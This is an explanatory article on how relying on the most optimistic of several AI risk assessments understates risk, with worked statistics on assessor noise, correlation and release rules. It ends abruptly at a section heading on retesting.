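# The winner's curse in AI risk assessment: acting on the most optimistic of several assessments

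## Several assessments of one risk, and what happens when the lowest is used

The winner's curse is the tendency, when the most extreme of several estimates of the same thing wins, for the winner to be the one that errs most in that direction. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an oil field is also the most likely to win it. Similarly, if several assessors judge how dangerous an AI system is, and whoever decides on its release goes by the most reassuring judgement, that judgement will on average understate the danger, even if every assessor is honest and careful.

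Suppose a company wants to know the chance that its new model will cause serious harm in its first year of use. The true chance is 10%, though nobody knows it. Three equally competent teams study the model separately. The work is difficult, and each team misses the truth by 4 percentage points, upwards or downwards with even odds, so that it reports either 14% or 6%. Over many such exercises every team's reports average 10%. The person who decides on the release sees only the lowest of the three figures. Eight combinations of reports can occur, all equally likely:

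| Case | Team A | Team B | Team C | Lowest | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% | 14% | 6% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 6% | 14% | 14% | 6% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 6% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 8.7% |
| 7 | 6% | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 10% |

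The lowest figure is 14% only when all three teams overestimate the risk, which happens in one case out of eight. In the other seven it is 6%. Its average is therefore 7%, three points below the true risk, even though no team deliberately understated the risk. The gap arises from choosing the lowest figure, because one team's underestimate always reaches the decision-maker, while an overestimate does so only if the other two teams have also overestimated. The *optimism bias* is the average amount by which the assessment that the decision-maker acts on understates the true risk, and here it is three points. If the company had used the mean of the three figures, or relied on a single team named in advance, the bias would have been zero. Using the highest figure would have overstated the risk by three points on average.

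A *risk assessment* here is any estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The assessor may be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator, a government institute or a forecaster. It matters for the winner's curse that they all estimate the same true quantity, a condition economists call *common value*. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) uses the standard example of a tract of land whose drilling rights are worth the same to every oil company. The companies disagree only because their experts' estimates of the oil differ. The condition can easily fail for AI. If team A had estimated the chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon, and team B the chance that it helps with a cyberattack, then 6% and 14% could both be right.

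Thaler also distinguishes two ways in which a winner can be cursed. In the milder case, the tract makes a profit, but less than the winner expected. In the worse case, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. The same distinction applies to AI risk. In the example, a company that accepts any risk below 12% makes no mistake in releasing the model, but it will face more harm than it planned for. A company whose limit is 8% will rely on the 6% figure and release a model it should have held back.

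The 4-point misses in the table are *noise*, error that varies by chance between assessments and averages to zero. *Shared bias* is error in the same direction in all the assessments. Suppose all three teams use the same test, and the model behaves better under it than it will with customers. The true risk is 15%, but the reports still average 10%. The mean of the three figures is then five points too low on average, and adding more teams with the same test would not reduce that error. The lowest figure is eight points too low on average, with five points from shared bias and three from selecting the lowest.

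The *error correlation* of two assessors, written ρ, is how far they tend to err in the same direction on the same system. The table assumes that ρ is 0, so one team's miss gives no information about another's. If ρ is 1, the teams always miss together. Only the first and last rows can then occur, and the lowest figure equals the other two and averages 10%. If the teams share a single miss half the time and err independently the other half, ρ is 0.5 and the lowest figure averages 8.5%. Correlated errors thus shrink the winner's curse, but teams that err together add little to what one team could have found alone. The shared tests and data that make them err together are often a source of shared bias too.

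The example also assumed that the teams were equally competent, and the problem gets worse if they are not. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, points out that choosing the best-looking of several plans favours those with the noisiest estimates, and the same holds for assessors. If team C misses by 8 points instead of 4, still with even odds either way, it reports either 2% or 18%. Team C is still unbiased, but it now supplies the lowest figure half the time instead of a third, and the average lowest figure falls from 7% to 5%. A decision-maker who goes by the lowest figure therefore unintentionally gives the most weight to the least reliable team.

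### Selection among assessors, among systems and among actors

Writers use three names for effects that rest on the same arithmetic and are easy to confuse. The winner's curse concerns several assessors of one system, as in the example so far.

The *optimizer's curse* concerns one assessor and several systems. Suppose a hospital has one team assess three models and buys the one with the lowest estimated risk. If all three models actually carry a 10% risk, the table still applies, with its columns now representing models, and the hospital will on average believe it has bought a model with a 7% risk. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased.

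Rival models may differ in risk, however, and then picking the one with the lowest estimate tends to select a safer model. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to that paper, give figures for three options whose estimates carry bell-shaped noise. When the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 of the noise's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. (In the three-team example that would be 3.4 points.) When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment falls to 0.54, and the chance of having picked the best option rises from 33% to 73%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it considerably understated the disappointment that remains when the options differ. Choosing among assessments of a single model has no such benefit, because the model is equally risky whichever assessment is used.

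Careful analysis of each option does not remove the problem either. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the common practice of fitting a statistical model to past data, using it to choose a policy, and then using a fitted model again to estimate the policy's benefit. They proved that large spurious benefits can arise even when the models are accurate, the data come from randomised treatment and the analysts split their sample. Such methods estimated gains of around 60% where the true effect was zero. That figure measures the error of fitted models, not of safety teams, so it can't be applied to AI risk, but the result is evidence against the claim that good estimates make selection harmless.

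The two effects can also combine. A developer may have three teams each assess three candidate versions of a model, then release the version with the most favourable report. In the coin-toss example, with nine independent reports on equally risky versions, the lowest estimate will be 6% in 511 cases out of 512.

The *unilateralist's curse* can arise without anyone comparing estimates. Suppose three companies each hold a model with the same 10% risk, and each releases its model if its own estimate is below 8%. Any one company does so half the time, but at least one of the three does so in seven cases out of eight. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They illustrate it with twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one judges the benefits greater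 than the costs, and the temperature drops for everybody. In their account, the effect has the same basic structure as the winner's curse, but the actors have different aims. A bidder wants the prize only if it is good for the bidder, whereas each of their actors wants what is good for all and misjudges it. The winner's curse leaves a decision-maker with an estimate that is too low, while the unilateralist's curse means that somebody takes a step too often. Bostrom and colleagues add that when any one party can block a step, it happens too rarely.

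### Where the idea comes from

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). The phrase first appeared in that article, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*. Oil companies had been buying drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico by sealed bid, and although the region held a lot of oil and gas, their investment since 1950 had paid less than the local credit union. The engineers' explanation was that companies win the tracts they overrate, and they wrote that a company that beats fifty rivals to a tract should feel ill. Companies valued the same tract very differently, and the highest bid among serious competitors was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest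 bids $370 million. Thaler notes that such gaps fit the explanation but don't prove that anyone bid irrationally.

Brown (1974), in a note on capital investment, found that the same thing happens inside a single firm, without any rivals. If a firm considers many projects and adopts a few, the adopted projects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. As Rasmusen (1992) restates it, firms reject projects with low measured values, so the over-optimistic measurements show up among the projects they adopt. Harrison and March (1984) extended the point to any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives and called the result postdecision surprise. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates for a post will hire a better person, but that person will be more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.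 Smith and Winkler then named the effect the optimizer's curse and gave a correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand.

The idea has appeared in petroleum engineering, corporate finance, the study of organisations and decision analysis, but it has also been forgotten. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, a statistician recalls publishing an article with much the same content a year after Smith and Winkler's. That article has been cited three times in twenty years. Smith and Winkler complained that people in their own field did not understand the effect well. This is a reason not to assume that people who assess AI systems, or act on the assessments, routinely allow for it.

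### Who assesses a frontier model, and who decides

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer tests it before release, and outsiders often do too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to writing Risk Reports that estimate the overall risk and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. It aims to have credible outside parties review them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risks. Version 3.0 also required a third party to review the report if the model passed a very high capability threshold and Anthropic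 had heavily redacted the report. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

More organisations have since begun assessing AI models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has access much like an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate the company's models. Government involvement has been less steady. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. By October the White House had dropped its objection to early British access,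 according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the American government had completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

Even with all these assessors, the developer ordinarily makes the decision. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and empowers public bodies to verify what they disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that this approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. When Anthropic brought in Accenture as an embedded evaluator, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility",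 and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic itself also chose to delay a model by six weeks in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of its safety reports, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," in an essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

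A developer in this position can read every assessment before it acts on any, which makes the winner's curse possible but not inevitable. An auctioneer sells to the highest bidder by rule, so the most optimistic bidder wins even if nobody prefers optimism. A developer with four assessments could instead average them, act on the most alarming one, or wait until the assessors had explained their disagreement. Some of the assessments may not compete, since a biosecurity group and a group that studies sabotage by AI systems measure different dangers. The first question for the later evidence is therefore whether developers and buyers in fact act on the most favourable assessment of the same risk.

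It also matters whether decision-makers who use the lowest assessment correct for having done so. Thaler notes that the winner's curse cannot occur among perfectly rational bidders, because each would work out what the tract is worth given that every rival thought less of it, and would bid accordingly. Economists have long argued over whether real bidders manage this, and *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* traces the dispute back to the engineers' claims about oil leases. Managers say they try to do this. In a survey on capital budgeting that Rasmusen cites, 80% of respondents thought that revenue forecasts were overstated, and 59% agreed that decision-makers adjust forecasts for optimism, while 20% disagreed. They may not adjust by the right amount. In the three-team example, adding three points to the lowest figure would make it right on average. But to make that correction,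 the decision-maker must know that three teams reported, how far such teams usually miss and that they missed independently, and a report that gives only the figure "6%" includes none of this information.

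## How large the optimism bias is

The size of the optimism bias depends on the number of assessors, how far each usually misses, and how correlated their errors are. In the three-team example, adding three points to the lowest figure corrected the bias on average. More generally, suppose that n assessors are each right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest report then understates the true risk by σ·m(n) on average, where m(n) is 0.56 for two assessors, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the errors of every pair of assessors have correlation ρ, the bias is σ·√(1−ρ)·m(n).

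These formulas apply to estimates of any quantity, but they are valid for AI risk only to the extent that the assessors are estimating the same risk and their errors roughly fit the formulas' assumptions.

### Why the lowest of n reports is too low by σ·m(n)

If each assessor is right on average, the lowest of their risk estimates is too low on average, unless they always agree. This is because the lowest estimate is never higher than that of any one assessor chosen in advance, and is sometimes lower. The result holds whatever the distribution of the errors, and whether or not they are independent.

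In this model, assessor i reports θ + σZ, where θ is the true risk and Z is drawn separately for each assessor from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since θ and σ are the same for every assessor, the lowest report is θ plus σ times the lowest of the n draws. The average error from using the lowest report is therefore σ times the average of the lowest draw. Because the normal distribution is symmetric around 0, the average of the lowest draw is the negative of the average of the highest.

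Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives the average of the highest draw from its distribution. The highest of n draws lies below some value z only if all n do. If one draw lies below z with probability Φ(z), all n do with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, which is the bell curve multiplied by n·Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹. That factor is below 1 for low values of z and above 1 for high ones, so it shifts weight upwards. With five draws it passes 1 at about the 67th percentile, so the top third of the bell curve gains weight and the rest loses it. The average of the reweighted curve is m(n). For the lowest report, the third of errors furthest in the reassuring direction gains weight instead.

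For two draws m(n) is exactly 1/√π, and for three it is 3/(2√π), or 0.846, which *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* calls the classic formula. Larger panels generally need numerical integration. Each added assessor raises the multiplier by less. The second adds 0.56, the third 0.28 and the tenth about 0.05, and a panel of fifty has a multiplier of only 2.25. A handful of assessors is therefore enough to produce most of the bias from taking the lowest figure.

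The lowest report is too low unless every assessor overestimates. The chance that they all do falls from one in eight with three independent assessors to one in 32 with five.

### Assessors who err together

Errors are often correlated because analyses share inputs. Smith and Winkler, in pages that Ben-Haim reprints, mention competing plans for an oil field that all use the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

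The factor √(1−ρ) comes from splitting each assessor's error into a common part, shared by all assessors, and an individual part. For the total spread to remain σ and the correlation to be ρ, the common part must have spread σ√ρ and the individual part σ√(1−ρ). The common part moves all the reports up or down together, so it doesn't affect which is lowest, and it averages to zero over many cases. The individual parts are independent, so the earlier derivation applies to them with σ√(1−ρ) in place of σ. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the moments of the ordered values, including their averages, from the independent case for any common correlation. Their result also covers negative correlations, for which the bias is larger than with independence.

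The square root means that moderate correlation helps less than one might expect. At ρ = 0.5 the bias is still 71% of its independent value, and at ρ = 0.9 it is still 32%. (In the coin-toss example a correlation of 0.5 halved the bias. There the teams shared their whole miss half the time, whereas here they share part of it every time.)

Correlation also makes the lowest report less predictable. Its standard deviation is 0.67σ with five independent assessors and 0.85σ at ρ = 0.5. The lowest figure now overstates the risk in one case out of six instead of one in 32, because the five assessors are more likely to err in the same direction. This is not an improvement, since they are also more likely to all be too low, and then none of the five reports would alert a reader to the higher risk.

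### A true risk of 1%

Small risks are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, because an assessor is more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some number of percentage points. Suppose the true risk is 1% and σ is half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2. About two-thirds of reports then lie between 0.32% and 3.2%.

With five independent assessors, the lowest report is too low by 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 3.8, so it is typically about 0.26%. If the assessors' errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.41 orders of magnitude and the lowest report is typically about 0.39%. If the errors are independent but σ is a full order of magnitude, so that two-thirds of reports lie between 0.1% and 10%, the lowest of five is typically about 0.07%.

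| Assessors | m(n) | Lowest report, σ = 0.5 | Lowest report, σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | Lowest report, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.52% | 0.63% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.17% | 0.29% | 0.03% |

The true risk is 1% in every row, and σ is in orders of magnitude. Doubling σ increases the optimism bias more than doubling the number of assessors does. With five assessors, doubling σ lowers the typical lowest estimate from 0.26% to 0.07%, whereas going from five assessors to ten lowers it only to 0.17%. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on how widely real assessors of AI systems disagree.

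"Typically" here refers to the geometric mean, which is found by averaging logarithms and converting back. The ordinary average is higher, because assessors who are unbiased on a log scale are not unbiased in probability. With σ at half an order of magnitude, a report one standard deviation too high is 3.2%, which is 2.2 percentage points above the true 1%, while a report one standard deviation too low is 0.32%, only 0.7 points below it. Because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, a single assessor's reports average 1.9%. Using one assessor's report to predict the number of accidents across a thousand such systems would therefore give, on average, nearly twice the right number.

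The lowest of five reports still averages only 0.35%, so the bias remains after the change of scale in this example, but this is not always so. With two assessors and σ at a full order of magnitude, the lower report is typically 0.27% and is below the truth three times out of four. But its ordinary average is about 1.4% (counting any report above 100% as 100%), because the few cases in which both assessors are far too high outweigh all the others. A claim that assessors are unbiased is incomplete without the scale. If it means that each assessor's probabilities average 1%, then the typical single report at half an order of magnitude must be about 0.52%, and the lowest of five is typically 0.14%.

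The log scale also fails at the top, since a large enough overestimate would put the reported risk above 100%. Models of this kind often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. For risks around 1%, the two scales are nearly the same.

### Shared bias and unequal assessors

So far we have assumed that every assessor is right on average. Arbuzov's general model of panels, juries and committees, in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), offers a way to relax this assumption. In the model, an evaluator's judgement, in log-odds, is the true value plus four kinds of error: a common part shared by all evaluators, a panel part shared only by those sitting together (because they trained alike, for instance), an individual part specific to one evaluator, and noise that is new at each judgement. The common and panel parts together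 are a panel's shared bias.

Shared bias adds in full to the selection effect, as in the three-team example. If the lowest of five assessors' reports would otherwise be 0.26%, a test that makes every assessor underestimate the risk by half would lower it to 0.13%. As Arbuzov points out, comparing two evaluators' judgements cancels whatever they share, so a study of how much they disagree can't detect it.

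Disagreement does, however, reveal the size of the individual errors that cause the winner's curse. The difference between two assessors' reports depends only on these errors, whose spread, σ√(1−ρ), is the quantity that multiplies m(n). With two assessors, the lower report is always below their mean by half the difference between them. If both are unbiased, the optimism bias is therefore half their average disagreement, whatever the distribution of their errors and however correlated they are. An observer can thus estimate the bias from selection without knowing ρ, but needs outside evidence, such as cases with known answers, to estimate the shared bias.

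If the same panel assesses one system after another, the panel part counts as bias because it recurs in every assessment. Over many different panels it averages out and counts as noise, like the common error in the derivation of √(1−ρ).

Individual biases add to the selection effect, because taking the lowest report selects for optimistic assessors as well as for random errors that happen to be low. Suppose the five assessors' biases average zero but have a spread of half an order of magnitude, the same as their noise. The combined spread is then 0.71 orders of magnitude, and the lowest report is typically 0.15% instead of 0.26%. If instead four assessors are unbiased and the fifth is half an order of magnitude too low on average, the fifth gives the lowest report 49% of the time, and the typical lowest report is 0.18%. This shifts the five assessors' average bias by only 0.1 orders of magnitude,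 but it shifts the typical lowest report by 0.17. Because the fifth assessor's bias is permanent, the same assessor will tend to give the lowest report on the next system too.

Unequal noise has a similar effect even when no assessor leans either way. With two assessors, each gives the lower report half the time, however noisy either one is. With three or more, the noisiest is the most likely to give the lowest. If one of three assessors is twice as noisy as the other two, it gives the lowest report 40% of the time and the others 30% each. The exact expression in *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* gives a bias of 1.17 times the other two assessors' σ, up from 0.85 when all three are equally noisy.

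The effect is stronger in larger groups. Arbuzov modelled ten bidders whose noise ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 in log-odds. The noisiest won 20.5% of contests and the most precise won 0.85%. A bidder with a perfect estimate would win only when all nine rivals erred in the losing direction, which happens once in 512 contests. The same holds for ten assessors when the lowest report wins, so a decision-maker who relies on the lowest report would almost never act on the judgement of someone who knew the exact risk. Real rankings show the same pattern. Six of the fifty top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania came from the smallest 3% of schools, four times their share, because small schools have noisy average scores.

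Heavy-tailed errors, where most misses are ordinary and a few are enormous, usually enlarge the bias, but this depends on what one holds fixed. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal distribution. If its middle half is as wide as that of the normal errors in the example, the lowest of five reports is typically 0.17% instead of 0.26%. If its standard deviation is the same instead, the multiplier for five assessors is slightly smaller than with normal errors (1.12 against 1.16), and it is larger only with eight or more assessors. An analyst who judges assessors' accuracy by their ordinary misses will therefore underestimate the bias if the tails are heavy.

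These estimates are all calculated from assumed numbers. Arbuzov applies the model to 31 reported patterns but compares the size of its predictions with measurements for only one, which is how often two conference committees accept different papers. The model predicted that 48.1% of the papers one committee accepted in 2014 would be missing from the other's list, and the measured figure was 49.5%. That comparison doesn't involve the model's bias terms, which nobody has yet estimated from a real panel. The model also assumes that evaluators don't talk to each other or respond to incentives, whereas AI assessors surely do.

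### One assessor and several systems

When a buyer or developer picks the system with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate is still too low on average, even if the systems really differ in risk. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. In terms of risk, it compares the chosen system with the one that is truly safest. The chosen system's estimate is no higher than the safest system's, or the buyer would not have chosen it, and its true risk is at least as high. So its estimate minus its true risk can't exceed the same difference for the safest system, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The bias disappears only if the buyer is certain to pick the safest system.

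In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, the same m(3) as for three assessors. As the options differ more in value, the disappointment shrinks much more slowly than the 2006 paper indicated. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the error, which was in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler then published corrected figures for the whole range of differences.

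| Distance between neighbouring options, in units of σ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Ben-Haim's lecture notes of December 2019 still reproduce the uncorrected 2006 figures. A reader who relied on them would think that options two standard deviations apart are practically free of the winner's curse, when the true disappointment is four times the published figure.

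More often one doesn't know how far apart the options are, only roughly how much such options vary. Let true risks vary between systems with a standard deviation τ, again following a bell curve. The estimates then vary with standard deviation √(σ²+τ²), because they contain both the real differences and the noise. The lowest of n estimates lies √(σ²+τ²)·m(n) below the average system. Of that distance, a share σ²/(σ²+τ²) is noise on average, and the rest is a real difference in safety. Multiplying the two gives the optimism bias:

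σ²/√(σ²+τ²) · m(n)

Arbuzov reaches the same result in different notation. When τ is zero, which is the case of several assessors and one system, the formula reduces to σ·m(n). The bias nearly vanishes when τ is much larger than σ.

Suppose a hospital compares five systems whose true risks are centred on 1%, with σ and τ both at half an order of magnitude. The system with the lowest estimate typically has an estimated risk of 0.15% and a true risk of 0.39%. It is safer than average, but the hospital has underestimated its risk by a factor of 2.6. If τ is a full order of magnitude, the typical estimate is 0.05% and the true risk is 0.09%. If all five systems have a true risk of 1%, the lowest estimate is typically 0.26%, even though the chosen system is no safer than the others.

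The hospital could also have several assessors judge each system and average their reports before choosing. Arbuzov models a similar case, in which a jury of AI judges scores twenty equally good models for a leaderboard. Under the assumed parameters, a single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 in log-odds, a factor of eight in the odds. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their tastes are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if their tastes are correlated at 0.9, and no number of judges with that correlation could bring it below 0.89. Shared liking for particular models causes the remaining error, because the judges all overrate the same winner. Being equally generous to every model does not affect the ranking. Likewise, risk assessors who are all too lenient towards one particular system will get it chosen, however many of them there are.

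### Does it matter if the choice was right anyway?

A common objection is that the curse need not lead to a bad decision. *The optimizer’s curse* notes that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the choice itself. If a buyer's estimates are all equally noisy and the buyer expected the same of every system beforehand, the proper correction moves each estimate towards that common expectation by the same proportion. The order doesn't change, so the buyer should still choose the system that looked safest before the correction.

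This is correct, but it doesn't cover the main case here. The lowest of several reports on one system gives only a level of risk, which the curse distorts, and doesn't identify a safer option. The level also matters whenever the decision depends on an absolute limit, as it did for the company that accepted risks up to 8%. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments from randomised experiments, separates finding the best treatment from estimating its effect. The first limits what the paper calls regret, but practitioners also need an accurate estimate of the effect "to justify deployment and set expectations". The best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants.

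The ranking is also reliable only when the estimates are equally noisy. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large errors and range from 36 to 60. Whoever takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

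Correcting risk estimates can also reverse their order. Suppose systems typically carry a 1% risk, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. A rough assessment, whose error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, puts system A at 0.3%. A careful one, with a standard deviation of a quarter of an order, puts system B at 0.5%. On a log scale, shrinkage keeps a fifth of A's apparent advantage over the typical system and four-fifths of B's, so the corrected estimates are 0.79% for A and 0.57% for B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, if the prior expectations are right, choosing by corrected estimates is never worse on average than choosing by raw ones, and is better if the two ever lead to different choices.

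### Does a Bayesian need the correction?

A deeper objection comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a prior, a distribution describing one's earlier beliefs, and updates it on the data. In 1994 the statistician Dawid pointed out that this update already takes all the data into account, so it gives the same answer for a quantity whether one picked that quantity in advance or because its estimate was extreme. If so, a decision-maker who has seen every assessment doesn't need to correct for having picked the lowest.

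Senn (2008) simulated drug trials in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. Each trial measured ten drugs, with noise whose variance was four times that of the drugs' true effects. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 trials and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The drugs picked for their high measurements did measure higher on average, but at any given measurement the expected true effect was the same in both groups. For each extra unit measured, the true effect rose by 0.19 units among the random drugs and 0.20 among the selected ones, against a theoretical value of 0.2. A Bayesian would shrink every measurement by four-fifths even without selection, and this also corrects for the selection, however many drugs are compared.

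The objection is sound in principle, but it depends heavily on the prior. The simulation used the exact distribution of drug effects as its prior and treated each drug as an independent draw from it. Senn then supposed that similar drugs belong to a class whose average effect is unknown, in which case the other measurements do affect the estimate for the top drug. In one example, the noise variance is half the prior variance, the highest measurement is 3 and the others average 1. With independent drugs, the Bayesian estimate for the top drug is 2, however many others there are. If all the drugs in the class have exactly the same effect, Senn's formula gives 1.27 for five drugs and 1.01 for a hundred.

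That last case matches several assessors of a single system, where every report estimates the same number. There the Bayesian estimate is the mean of all the reports, moved somewhat towards the prior. It needs no correction for the lowest report, because that report gets no more weight than any other. The argument therefore supports combining all the assessments rather than acting on the lowest.

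*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the guarantee of zero average surprise also requires the decision-maker's prior to match the distribution that the true values come from. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which shrinks the estimates too little and leaves part of the bias in place. The right width is hard to know for new AI systems because there are few past cases of serious harm to learn from.

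Finally, the decision-maker must see all the reports. If five assessors put a risk at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.7% and 5%, each with σ at half an order of magnitude, someone who reads all five and has no strong prior will settle on about 1%. Someone who receives only the 0.2% estimate needs to know how many assessments it was the lowest of. Correcting for the average bias would give 0.38% if there were two assessors, 0.76% if there were five and about 1.2% if there were ten.

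## When a single clearance is enough to release

Release is a yes-or-no decision, and an assessor may report only whether the model is safe enough. Suppose five independent assessors study an unsafe model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough (a false clearance). If one clearance is enough, the developer releases the model 41% of the time, because the chance that all five object is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Requiring a majority to clear the model lowers the chance of release to about 0.9%, and requiring all five lowers it to 0.001%.

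Strict rules also block safe models. If each assessor wrongly blocks a safe model 20% of the time, a unanimity rule blocks it 67% of the time. The table shows both kinds of error, first for independent assessors and then for assessors whose errors are correlated (ρ = 0.5).

| Clearances needed | Unsafe model released, ρ = 0 | Unsafe model released, ρ = 0.5 | Safe model blocked, ρ = 0 | Safe model blocked, ρ = 0.5 |
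|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 25% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 9.1% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 26% | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 67% | 44% |

The correlated columns assume that all five assessors give one common verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. Unanimity then releases an unsafe model one time in 20 instead of one in 100,000. That is hardly better than majority rule, yet unanimity still blocks more than three times as many safe models. The figures depend on how the assessors' errors are correlated. If some unsafe models are harder to catch than others, a beta-binomial distribution with the same ρ puts the chance of releasing an unsafe model at 8.4% under majority rule and 2.4% under unanimity.

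The 10% depends on how far the model's risk is over the limit. With a limit of 0.5% and independent assessors whose errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, a model with a true risk of 1% is cleared by each assessor 27% of the time and by at least one of five 80% of the time. If the true risk is 5%, ten times the limit, each assessor clears the model only 2% of the time, but at least one of five still does so 11% of the time. A rule that one clearance is enough is therefore more likely to release a model that is moderately over the limit than one that is far over it.

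### Organisations in which one unit can approve

The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares the same rules as ways of running a firm or an economy. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project, even one that another unit has rejected, whereas in a hierarchy every level must approve it, so one rejection ends it.

If each of two units approves a project with probability f, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1−f)² and a hierarchy with probability f². The difference, 2f(1−f), is the chance that the two units disagree. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so the better structure depends on the projects the units disagree about. With the error rates above, two assessors disagree about 32% of safe models and 18% of unsafe ones. If nine models in ten are safe, requiring both clearances is better only if releasing an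 unsafe model does more than 16 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good.

Most real bodies fall between the extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and level of consensus to require when each additional evaluation has a cost. Arbuzov notes that models in this tradition assume the units' errors are independent. He also gives a formula for panels that average their scores, in which k members whose biases have correlation ρ remove bias as well as k/[1+(k−1)ρ] independent members would. Five members at ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.7 independent members, and twelve at ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1.

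This arithmetic assumes that assessors judge the same way under every rule. But under unanimity, an objection changes the outcome only if everyone else has cleared the model. An assessor who realises this may take the others' presumed approval as evidence of safety and drop a well-founded doubt. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* reports that earlier theory and experiments found unanimity a poor way to pool information, but describes how it can work well when members gain or lose personally by how they vote. Majority rule lets such members leave the responsibility to the rest, because a single vote often doesn't decide the outcome, while unanimity makes every member equally responsible. An assessor who stands to lose a client by objecting arguably has this kind of personal stake.

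### Retesting until a pass

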